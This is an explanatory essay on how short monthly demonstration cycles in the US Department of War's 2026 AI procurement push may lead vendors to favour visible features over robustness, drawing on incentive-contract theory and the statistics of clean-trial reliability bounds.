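# How short demonstration cycles shape what AI vendors optimize and what evaluators miss

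## Short demonstration cycles in AI procurement

A demonstration cycle is the interval at which a vendor must show progress to a buyer to win or keep funding. In traditional defence purchasing, this interval lasts years, from the award of the contract to delivery. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, now wants to buy artificial intelligence (AI) on much shorter cycles, with vendors showing progress every month or quarter. Supporters expect short cycles to expose faults early and get useful software to soldiers sooner. Critics fear that vendors will work on whatever can impress an official within a month, and put off the slower job of making the system hold up on bad data, in bad weather or against an enemy who is trying to break it.

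### The older sequence and its tests

In the older way of buying, military staff write down what a system must do, a company develops it, independent testers try it out, and a senior official decides whether to put it into production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the average time for major weapons programmes at 12 years. That may be optimistic, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), because programme officials have not updated their delivery dates to reflect recent delays. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee that the old programmes too often produced things that were obsolete on arrival or "solved the wrong problems".

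Testing happens at two points in the sequence. The vendor or the programme office usually runs developmental testing, to find and fix faults while engineers are still building the system. For example, an engineer flies a new drone, sees the video link drop whenever the aircraft banks, and moves the antenna. Later, in operational testing, independent testers judge whether the system works in service. They might give the drone to ordinary soldiers and send them out at night with a jammer running nearby.

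In a demonstration, a vendor shows its system doing a task in conditions that the vendor knows or largely knows beforehand. For example, a company might fly its drone across a field where it has rehearsed all week. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It could consist of a thousand aerial photographs, with a point for every vehicle that the software finds.

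Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions differ from those it was built or demonstrated in. The official definition, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is similar and covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". The memorandum separately defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Software that finds every truck in photographs of desert but misses half of them in snow is reliable in the desert but not robust. A demonstration in the desert is good evidence of that reliability but provides almost no evidence of how the software performs in snow.

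A hidden failure mode is a way of failing that the test in use is unlikely to reveal. Suppose software meant to detect trucks has learned to detect tyre tracks in sand instead. If every photograph in the benchmark shows both, the software gets a perfect score, and the fault appears only when a truck is parked on a paved road.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The main current example of short cycles is the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 9 January 2026 and addressed to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Swarm Forge is a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) for battle management. Ender's Foundry is for simulation, Open Arsenal for turning technical intelligence into weapons quickly, and Project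 Grant for deterrence. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents develops agents for office work.

Each project has one accountable leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The military users who are due to take over each system had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. The monthly requirement formally applies to project leaders, not vendors, but funding decisions put pressure on vendors too. Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the effort, to create metrics for system usage and mission impact. He wrote that decisions about future funding and which capabilities to drop would "principally be made on the basis of these metrics". The CDAO must also measure how fast each project deploys.

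The plan also ranks projects "by speed and impact". Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. The ranking covers this "extended pack" and some older and classified efforts, but the wording does not clearly include the first seven.

The cycle for commercial AI models is 30 days. The office must arrange with vendors to have the newest models in use within that time after public release, and this "shall be a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. Current practice is much slower. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study of how the military services buy, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

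Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, this begins as a call to remove obstacles to testing but ends by counting testing among the obstacles. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) interprets testing as one of the obstacles. The remedy fits that reading, since a monthly Barrier Removal Board may now waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office in 2025.

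Some safeguards remain. As Courtney points out, the department's testing manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, and Congress, in its defence act for fiscal 2026, ordered a team to write performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. In NSPM-11, which followed in June, President Trump asked for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models and, within 120 days, for standard methods of testing them. Kane and Chaudhry complain that this order made no office responsible for assurance and directed no funds to it. That is a little harsh, because Trump did assign named officials to write the methods, though the public text doesn't make anyone responsible for holding a model back until it has passed.

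Hegseth's reasons were that military AI is a race and that commercial models improve by the month, so a force that waits will be working with old ones. He argued that small teams competing on open measures of results made the American AI industry what it is, and that the department should copy them by putting a system in operators' hands, collecting their reactions "within days not years", and updating it faster than an enemy can adapt. The projects are to run on "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". Where speed and caution conflict, he held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

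The last of these is a judgement, and Hegseth offered no evidence for it. It is easier to accept for an assistant that drafts memos, where a person can correct the mistake, than for software that proposes targets. The argument from failure is stronger, because good software teams do work this way, and the older sequence provided continuous use by real operators late or not at all. But people learn from a failure only if somebody notices it, and a hidden failure mode is by definition one that the people watching are likely to miss. Measuring usage can also miss failures, because a tool that makes mistakes can still be popular.

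Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, warned that the new standards may shift the choice of suppliers towards "update cadence, observed performance" and a willingness to support any lawful military use. This is a forecast, so it doesn't show what vendors went on to do.

### What is known of the July demonstrations

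There is no public account of how any of the systems performed. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the department had missed its July deadline and had made no statement on the status of the projects. The second claim is too strong, since officials had spoken about several projects in May and June. The monthly demonstrations go to two senior officials, so they may have taken place without being reported publicly.

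Swarm Forge is the best documented of the projects, and it also requires vendors themselves to perform. CDAO's call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), appeared on 16 March and asked for a five-page paper and a one-page chart. It promised quarterly events, called Crucibles, that would produce packages of drones, software and tactics ready to pass to military units in 90 days or less. Entrants had to fly at least four drones at once, using vehicles and control software from more than one vendor, and complete a mission such as finding and striking a target while communications were poor or cut off. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the office received 133 submissions and picked 25 companies for an event in Florida on 22–26 June, 14 weeks after the call. Awards were to follow from the event, according to *Pentagon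 preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (DefenseScoop, 2026). Orders similarly follow from the department's separate drone competition, whose September winners are to supply about 60,000 aircraft between them, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

The buyer asked for some robustness by making bad communications part of the task, in a form that spectators could see. But entrants knew about this difficulty three months ahead and could prepare for it specifically. The scores might help to show whether the requirement or the advance notice mattered more, but the department does not appear to have published any.

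Agent Network officially launched on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", while people make every targeting decision. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gives no results. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Defense One, 2026) quotes a defence official from outside the project who was enthusiastic about agents in general but conceded that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, praised AI for recognising targets but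 said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Damchik was not speaking of Agent Network, but its task includes some target recognition and some intelligence analysis.

GenAI.mil's numbers count users and agents. Stanley gave a figure of over 1.2 million users in May, with more than 60,000 agents deployed. By September the platform had over 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Even simple counts can vary between sources. *Agent Network*, a round-up of the seven projects by the trade group Potomac Officers Club, cites a Pentagon source who said that staff had created over 100,000 agents within five weeks of getting the tool. Neither agent count comes with the share of agents that anyone still uses or has checked.

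The platform also gives a rough check on the 30-day aim. The January announcement, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, listed xAI's Grok among the platform's models. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported when OpenAI expected to add ChatGPT. Both arrived on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). These dates suggest that approvals still determine how quickly models are added, but they don't prove that the 30-day rule has failed, because connecting a new supplier takes more work than updating an existing supplier's model.

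The round-up gives only the stated aims of Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant, although the CDAO advertised a June hackathon in San Diego to support Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Its programmes and open calls continue under the new name, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

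### Contracts that allow short cycles

Short demonstration cycles need contracts that can be awarded quickly. The most flexible kind is the "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Its use has spread widely, but it must still involve research or a prototype, as MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) explains. Stanley told Congress that the AI office had cut the time to award one from years to as little as 45 days. If the department chose the vendor competitively and the prototype succeeded, the law also allows it to give that vendor a production contract without further competition. The demonstration at the end of a small prototype agreement can therefore be worth far more to a company than the agreement itself.

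The middle tier of acquisition lets programmes for larger systems skip much of the usual paperwork if they can build a prototype, or field a nearly finished product, within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) records growing use of this route. Concern about what enters it has also grown. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. The route does not speed up the engineering itself, and Breaking Defense reports that these efforts also keep overrunning their deadlines.

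Software has its own acquisition pathway, built around frequent releases to users instead of one large delivery. In a March directive, the Department of Defense (2025) made it the preferred route for all software development, with other transactions and "commercial solutions openings" (open calls that companies answer with short pitches) as the default ways to solicit and award the work. The case for the pathway rests partly on security. *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*, from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, argues that slow delivery leaves systems open to enemies who adapt.

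Civilian agencies also test AI tools before buying them. In May 2024 California announced agreements with five companies to try out generative AI for tasks such as easing traffic jams and answering tax questions. The state paid each company one dollar, had its own employees test the tools for six months, and waited until afterwards to decide on a full contract. The fee could not have covered the work, so the companies' reward was what the state might buy next. Military prototype agreements create the same incentive, but with much higher stakes and a shorter trial before the decision.

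Critics of short demonstration cycles claim that they lead vendors to shift effort from robustness to whatever shows at the next demonstration, and that the buyer's evaluators miss the result. If vendors do this, scores on the demonstrated task should climb from one month to the next while scores under changed conditions stay flat or fall, and the gap should be smaller among vendors on longer cycles. If evaluators miss it, users will run into failures in service that the tests before payment did not reveal. The critics are wrong, at least for that system and that buyer, if performance under changed conditions rises in step with the demonstrated score.

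## Working out what a cycle rewards before it begins

The critics' argument has four premises, and a buyer can check each of them before signing a contract. First, the vendor has a limited number of engineers, so time spent on one task is taken from others. Second, only some of their work is visible at the next demonstration. Third, the buyer bases payment on the visible work. Fourth, the vendor's managers care enough about the money to assign engineers accordingly. If all four hold, effort shifts from robustness to visible features even if nobody cheats.

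Suppose a company makes software that finds vehicles in drone video. Its engineers can spend March adding a map for commanders to tap on, or working out why the software loses vehicles in fog. An official at the April demonstration will see the map, but will see how the software performs in fog only if that morning is foggy.

### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't capture. The model supports their concern, because it shows that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be on any other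 task that competes for the same attention.

When a worker has one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus on the measured one rises and falls with B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, sometimes to nothing. The bonus should grow if work on one task makes the other easier, because C₁₂ is then negative.

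Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and maddening. A homeowner can measure lateness but not the builder's care or the quality of the advice. In the model, a builder paid a flat fee will do some work and divide the hours as the homeowner asks. Even a small bonus for speed makes an hour of hurrying worth more to the builder than an hour of care, so the builder spends every hour hurrying. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus. This all-or-nothing result depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable, and a real software company would probably shift its staff more gradually.

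A buyer who wants vendors to compete can't easily switch to flat fees. Another remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. In procurement, the buyer could pay one team by results for new features and a second team a fixed fee to make the system work reliably in bad conditions.

The argument doesn't depend on repeated demonstrations, since the builder divides the hours only once. An annual demonstration that doesn't measure robustness would also distort effort. Cycle length matters because it affects how long a weakness has to come to light before the buyer pays.

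### An invented example

In this made-up example, a vendor has 10 engineer-weeks to divide between visible features (d weeks) and robustness (r weeks). The system's true value to its users is 10√d + 10√r. Because of the square roots, each additional week on either one adds less value than the week before. One week on features is worth 10 points, while four weeks are worth 20.

The buyer pays according to a score of 10√d + w × 10√r, where w is visibility, the chance that a weakness in robustness shows before the buyer pays. The score equals the true value when w is 1, and robustness earns the vendor nothing when w is 0.

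The vendor's score is highest when extra time on either job would raise it at the same rate. Extra time on features raises the score at a rate of 5/√d, and extra time on robustness raises it at a rate of w × 5/√r. Setting these equal gives √r/√d = w, so r/d = w². Because of the square, halving visibility cuts the ratio of robustness work to feature work to a quarter of what it was.

Now suppose that each month a hidden weakness has a 5% chance of surfacing. After m months, w is 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

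| Months before payment | Visibility (w) | Share of effort on robustness | Value of visible features | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 31.6 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 2% | 31.3 | 35.8 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 7% | 30.6 | 38.7 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 17% | 28.7 | 41.9 |
| Best possible split | 1 | 50% | 22.4 | 44.7 |

An official who watched only the features would rank these systems in the reverse order of their value. The monthly vendor's demonstration scores highest, at 31.6 points, but its system delivers the least value.

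The size of the loss depends on the assumptions. If weaknesses surfaced at 20% a month, the monthly vendor would deliver 37.2. But adding the two kinds of value overstates the worth of fragile systems, since a drone that flies well until someone jams it may be worth nothing in a war. If the two kinds of value multiplied, as they roughly do for the homeowner, the same monthly split would deliver a tenth of the best possible value and the twelve-month split about three quarters. The example also compares equal amounts of work and leaves out the benefit of getting a system months earlier.

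### Borrowing from later results

Vendors still polish their demonstrations when buyers expect it and allow for it. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explains why with a model of company managers who care about both long-run earnings and today's share price. The managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by cutting customer service. Outsiders see the earnings but not the cut.

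Investors in the model expect some inflation and subtract it from every company's figures. They would subtract the same amount from an honest manager's figures, making that company look worse than it is, so every manager inflates. Everyone would be better off if all the managers stopped, but any manager who stopped alone would lose out. Vendors are in the same position if a buyer marks every demonstration down by a fixed amount for polish.

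In Stein's model, the pressure grows with the share of their stock that managers sell at the current price and with the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones. Managers keep borrowing until one more dollar today costs (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r) next year, where r is the discount rate, π is the share sold and α is the weight on current earnings. With r at 10%, π at 0.1 and α at 0.5, managers would give up $1.83 next year to show an extra dollar now. If they sold no stock at the current price, they would stop at $1.10, which is the efficient point.

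For a buyer, α is the weight that officials give to this month's demonstration when they predict how the finished system will perform. Stein thought start-ups with no product yet might feel less pressure, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. The vendor of an early prototype should likewise feel less pressure than the vendor of a nearly finished system, provided that officials treat the prototype's first results as weak evidence. Stein also expected managers to avoid cutting investments that outsiders can easily see, such as new factories. A buyer therefore has reason to look at fault logs and test records as well as the demonstration.

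### Why early failure needs protection

Sometimes a vendor can make a system robust through routine work, such as testing it in more kinds of weather. At other times the vendor needs a new approach that will do worse at first. For example, a company might have to rebuild a daylight detector around heat sensors so that it works at night, and for several months the new version could do worse at noon than the old one.

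*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) examines how to pay for this second kind of work. In its model, a worker has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the worker can shirk, use a familiar method or explore a new one. The new method is less likely than the familiar one to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is probably better. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method.

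Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned the model into a game about digging for gold. A familiar mountain yields 100 nuggets half the time. An unexplored one is either rich, and always yields 100, or empty. In one version the chance that it is rich is 35%. Digging twice in the familiar mountain produces 100 nuggets on average. Trying the unexplored one first produces an average of 35 in the first round and 67.5 in the second, because a player who finds nothing returns to the familiar mountain. Exploring therefore produces more gold overall (102.5 nuggets against 100) but less in the first round (35 against 50), so an employer who pays for first-round gold gives people a reason not to explore.

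In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success and rewards success in the second period. If the new method is especially risky, the contract also pays for early failure, because failure is then a sign that the worker tried the method. A series of short contracts can't reproduce this arrangement. It costs the employer more, and if the new method is sufficiently harder for the worker than the old one, it can't get anyone to try the new method at all.

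Manso also found that people exploring new methods need prompt feedback so they know when to stop, but his contract attaches no punishment to that feedback. Monthly demonstrations could therefore help as feedback but do harm as a basis for funding. Hegseth's strategy uses results for both. In Manso's model, the threat of losing the contract stops people from shirking but also pushes them back to the familiar method.

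People may avoid failure even when they have official permission to fail. Manso recounts how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

In the gold game, 30 people each played under three kinds of pay. In the base case, 24 explored when paid a share of the second round's gold only, nine when paid a share of the gold from both rounds, and three when paid a fixed wage. The published version, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), centres on a longer game in which players ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district. The most profitable spot was by the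 school, but it needed a very different recipe.

All players saw their profits after every round, so they all got results at the same interval. The share who finished at the school was 40% among players who earned half the profits from all 20 rounds, 60% among those on a fixed wage, and 80% among those who earned half the profits from only the last ten rounds. When the experimenters told players paid for the last ten rounds that poor early profits would end the game, the share fell to 45%. Adding a payment for those whose game ended early raised it to 65%. This is good evidence that pay can suppress exploration even when the cycle stays the same. But the players were individuals in a session of about an hour, and finding a better place to sell lemonade is only loosely similar to making software robust.

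### Scientists on longer and shorter funding

The closest evidence from real technical work is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, typically appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them switch projects, its first review is lenient, and its reviewers give detailed advice. Scientists who lose the appointment get two more years of funding to wind down. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, lasts about three years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

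The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on government grants. The funding wasn't assigned at random, so to make the groups comparable, they gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the institute's scientists. They then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments. They dropped 49 people who had no good match, which left 417.

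In the preferred estimate, the appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences. The appointed scientists also had about 35% more flops (papers that did worse than anything they had published before), and they moved further from their earlier topics. The flops are useful evidence because a programme that merely picked better scientists should not produce more of them.

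The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and their rates diverged only after four or five. A reviewer who checked at year three would have seen no benefit.

The study cannot separate the effect of the longer cycle from the effects of the better feedback, greater freedom and generous budgets that the institute's scientists also had. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers than government-funded scientists. The "short" cycle lasted three years, far longer than anything the Pentagon is proposing, and the study measured originality, not robustness. It supports the claim that a lenient and patient funder gets riskier work, but a software buyer can't use it to estimate the harm done by monthly demonstrations.

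### Evidence on frequency alone

Changes in how often companies report come closer to isolating the effect of the interval. Between 1950 and 1970, American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared companies before and after they began reporting more often and found a large fall in investment. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, companies forced by new rules to report more often cut annual investment by 1.5% to 1.9% of their total assets, or roughly a sixth to a fifth of the average of about 9%. Their efficiency and sales growth then declined, which makes it less likely that they were cutting waste.

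The laboratory experiment in *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* found a smaller effect, with frequent reports making people's investment decisions only modestly more short-sighted. People also overinvested as much as they did with infrequent reports, so the closer scrutiny did not bring the benefit its supporters expect. Asking people to state non-binding investment plans reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent.

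Both studies suggest that a shorter interval does some harm by itself. But they concern investment rather than product quality, and the companies were answering to shareholders, who can't test the product in difficult conditions, whereas a demonstration cycle can include such a test.

### Where the premises can fail

Features and robustness don't always compete for effort. Cleaner training data can improve both the demonstration and performance in fog, which in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula would justify a stronger reward for visible results. A small company may also need to win the first demonstration before it can afford to hire a test engineer. The conflict is strongest for work that helps only in conditions the demonstration leaves out, such as a backup for lost satellite navigation.

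People don't always work on what gets funded, either. Azoulay and colleagues describe how, in 1980, government reviewers liked two of the geneticist Mario Capecchi's proposed projects and advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into the third, knowing that failure would end his grant, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. A vendor's engineers may likewise fix the fog problem out of professional pride, but planning a procurement around this would be unwise because their managers decide who works on what.

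Repeat business is a more dependable protection. The invented example treats each payment as if it were the vendor's last. If the vendor instead expects twelve monthly payments, each depending on everything it has built so far, a weakness left in the first month has a 5% chance of surfacing by the first payment and a 46% chance by the twelfth, or 27% on average across the payments. For the first month's work, w is therefore 0.27, robustness gets 7% of the effort and true value rises from 33.2 to 38.8. The protection weakens as the last payment approaches, and a vendor that expects to lose its place after one poor month will care less about later payments. Holding back some of the money until the system has been in service would also raise w.

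Ownership can have a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that owners of fast-food franchise branches keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A branch owner suffers if the kitchen wears out, so the chain can safely offer a strong reward for selling burgers. A vendor that hopes to sell the same drone software for ten years has a comparable reason to maintain it, which a vendor building a throwaway prototype lacks. Reputation also requires users to report faults, somebody to trace them to the right vendor, and the officials who award the next contract to hear about them.

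Short cycles can also raise visibility if they lead more people to use the system. The 5% a month in the example represents faults found by chance. Suppose the buyer adds a trial before each payment, under conditions the vendor doesn't know in advance, and the trial exposes a weakness 40% of the time. After one month, w is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.43. The vendor puts 16% of its effort into robustness, and true value is 41.5, almost as much as the 41.9 from waiting a year without the trial. Adding the trial and waiting a year raises it to 43.9.

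A long programme that ends in one large demonstration can be worse than any of these. If nobody outside the company uses the system before the demonstration, its weaknesses don't surface, and w is zero however many years have passed. The vendor puts all ten weeks into features and delivers 31.6, less than the monthly vendor. Stein's argument applies here as well, because the vendor will care a great deal about a single event that decides a production contract. Critics of monthly demonstrations should compare them with this arrangement as well as with an ideal of patient engineering.

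The evidence gives a buyer more reason to worry about what payment depends on than about the length of the cycle. Changing only the basis of pay doubled the share of lemonade sellers who found the best location, while changing only the frequency of reports had a modest effect in the laboratory and a larger one among real companies. These studies measured different things, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Changing the measure can also be easier than lengthening the cycle, and it keeps the benefit of early feedback. But the measure can drift even when the cycle stays the same, as when a buyer begins by praising accuracy and later funds whichever tool has the most users. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as another problem of divided effort, and note that investors shift the emphasis they place on each.

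### Questions for the buyer

A buyer can work through these questions in an afternoon, preferably with an engineer who has built a similar system and someone who will have to use this one.

- What could a vendor leave undone this month without anyone noticing at the demonstration? For a drone this might include flying in rain, recovering from a lost signal and resisting false commands.
- How likely is each of these weaknesses to show before payment? A rough guess is enough, since a visibility of 0.05 and one of 0.5 call for very different plans.
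- What does the vendor lose if a fault appears after payment? If the honest answer is nothing, the buyer shouldn't rely on reputation.
- What happens to a vendor that has one bad month? If it loses its funding, few vendors will risk a rebuild that makes the system worse before it gets better.
- Which work improves both the demonstration and performance in harder conditions? The buyer can reward that work strongly with little risk.
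- If the interval were three times as long and nothing else changed, which of these answers would be different? Those answers reflect the length of the cycle. The others reflect what the buyer measures, and a longer cycle won't fix them.

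## How much a demonstration can prove

A buyer can calculate a weakness's visibility, the chance that it shows before payment, from how often it causes a failure and how many trials the system goes through. Suppose a drone gets lost on one mission in 200. If flights are independent, its chance of completing 20 without a failure is 0.995²⁰, or 90%, and its chance of completing 100 is 61%. The weakness therefore has a visibility of only 10% in a 20-flight demonstration, although a unit that flies 200 missions would encounter it about once on average.

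### Counting clean trials

If a system completes every trial in a demonstration without failing, the buyer can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. When the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the buyer can rule out every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Once n passes about 30, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

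| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a 1-in-200 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 98% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 299 | 1% | 22% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 5% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect system always passes 20 trials, but one that fails 10% of its missions still passes all of them 12% of the time, so a buyer who sees 20 clean trials could have either. The 95% applies to the method, so a buyer who uses it on many systems will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

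Some industries accept weaker evidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. At that level, 14 trials without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate below 5%, instead of the 59 needed at 95% confidence. A vendor that advertises "95% reliability" should therefore also state the confidence level.

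One failure in 20 trials raises the bound to 21.6%. With one failure, a buyer needs 93 trials to support a failure rate of 5% or less. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials and the definition of a failure in advance. A tester who throws out a bad flight as a "range problem", keeps flying until the record looks good, or reports the best of several runs will get a bound that is too low.

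### When the system changes every month

Suppose a vendor delivers a new release each month from January to June, and each one passes 100 trials without a failure. The upper bound on each release's failure rate is about 3%. Pooling all 600 trials lowers the bound to 0.5%, which looks much better in a briefing.

The 0.5% is a valid bound on the average failure rate of the six releases. But soldiers will use only the June release, and the bound applies to it only if the updates did not raise the failure rate. If the June update introduced a fault that ruins one mission in 50, June's trials would have a 13% chance of not revealing it, and the 500 earlier trials could not have revealed it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) points out that RAND's calculation for cars also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

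Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the update. If engineers changed only the colours on the commander's map, and the map shares no code with the vehicle detector, the detector's old trials still count. If they retrained the detector, it is safest to restart the count from zero. The same goes for replacing the language model inside an assistant, as the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models would require. Testers can replay recorded inputs from earlier trials on the new version with little effort, which will catch old faults that the update has brought back but not new faults that those inputs don't trigger.

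### Borrowing evidence from earlier versions

Ignoring the earlier months can also be too harsh. An old failure may no longer be relevant, because engineers fix the failures they find, but reliability growth models try to account for this by fitting a curve to the failures over time and reading the current failure rate from the end of it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defence systems, explains that reliability usually rises in steps as engineers test, analyse and fix. The early steps are usually the largest because the most frequent faults tend to appear first.

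In a common version, the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures after t trials is λtᵝ, where λ sets the scale and a β below 1 means failures are becoming rarer. The current failure rate is β times the average rate over all trials so far. For example, if a system has 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 failures in six months of 100 trials each, a curve with β at about 0.5 fits well. The average is 12 failures in 600 trials, or 2%, so the current rate is about 1% under the model. The last month's single failure in 100 trials also suggests 1%, but the upper bound from that month alone is 4.7%. The growth estimate uses all 12 failures, so luck affects it less, provided the curve is right.

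The growth curve is most believable when the system's basic design and the test conditions stay the same, and engineers can name the cause of each failure and show that they removed it. The latest results must also fit the curve. If they don't because fixes have produced several different configurations, the software reliability handbook from CSIAC (2013), a Defense Department information centre, advises against using the curve to assess the newest configuration or predict later results. A growth model also doesn't help with six months without a failure, because it has no failures to fit. A buyer who wants growth tracking should put it in the contract, because the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) is marked as guidance that nobody may cite as a requirement.

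Even a line that appears to fit the data well can be too optimistic. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) fitted a line to data from a debugging experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, then on 10.7%, 0.26%, 0.21%, 0.12% and 0.08% after the next five. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with a straight line was −0.91, and the line implied that each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. It predicted a rate of 0.006% after the next fix, a twelvefold improvement, but none of the last three fixes had even halved the rate. The two large early gains made the line steep, so a buyer who relied on it would have expected much more from the next fix than the recent ones had delivered.

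### Trials that repeat each other

All of these bounds hold only if trials are independent, and trials in a demonstration often aren't. The same crew may fly the same drone over the same field in the same weather all week. Suppose the drone's camera fails in fog, and fog covers the test range on one day in five. A vendor that makes 20 flights on each of five days has a 33% chance of meeting no fog. In that case, the buyer would count 100 clean flights and claim a failure rate below 3% for a drone that will fail on a fifth of its days in service. The flights sampled only five days of weather, so the upper bound on the share of days when the drone fails is 45%.

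Most repetition is less extreme. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, the 100 flights count as about 15 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3% to about 18%. If the same flights were spread over 50 days, two a day, they would count as about 77, and the bound would be about 4%. This is a rough guide when there are no failures, and the buyer can't estimate ρ from a clean record, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume a value.

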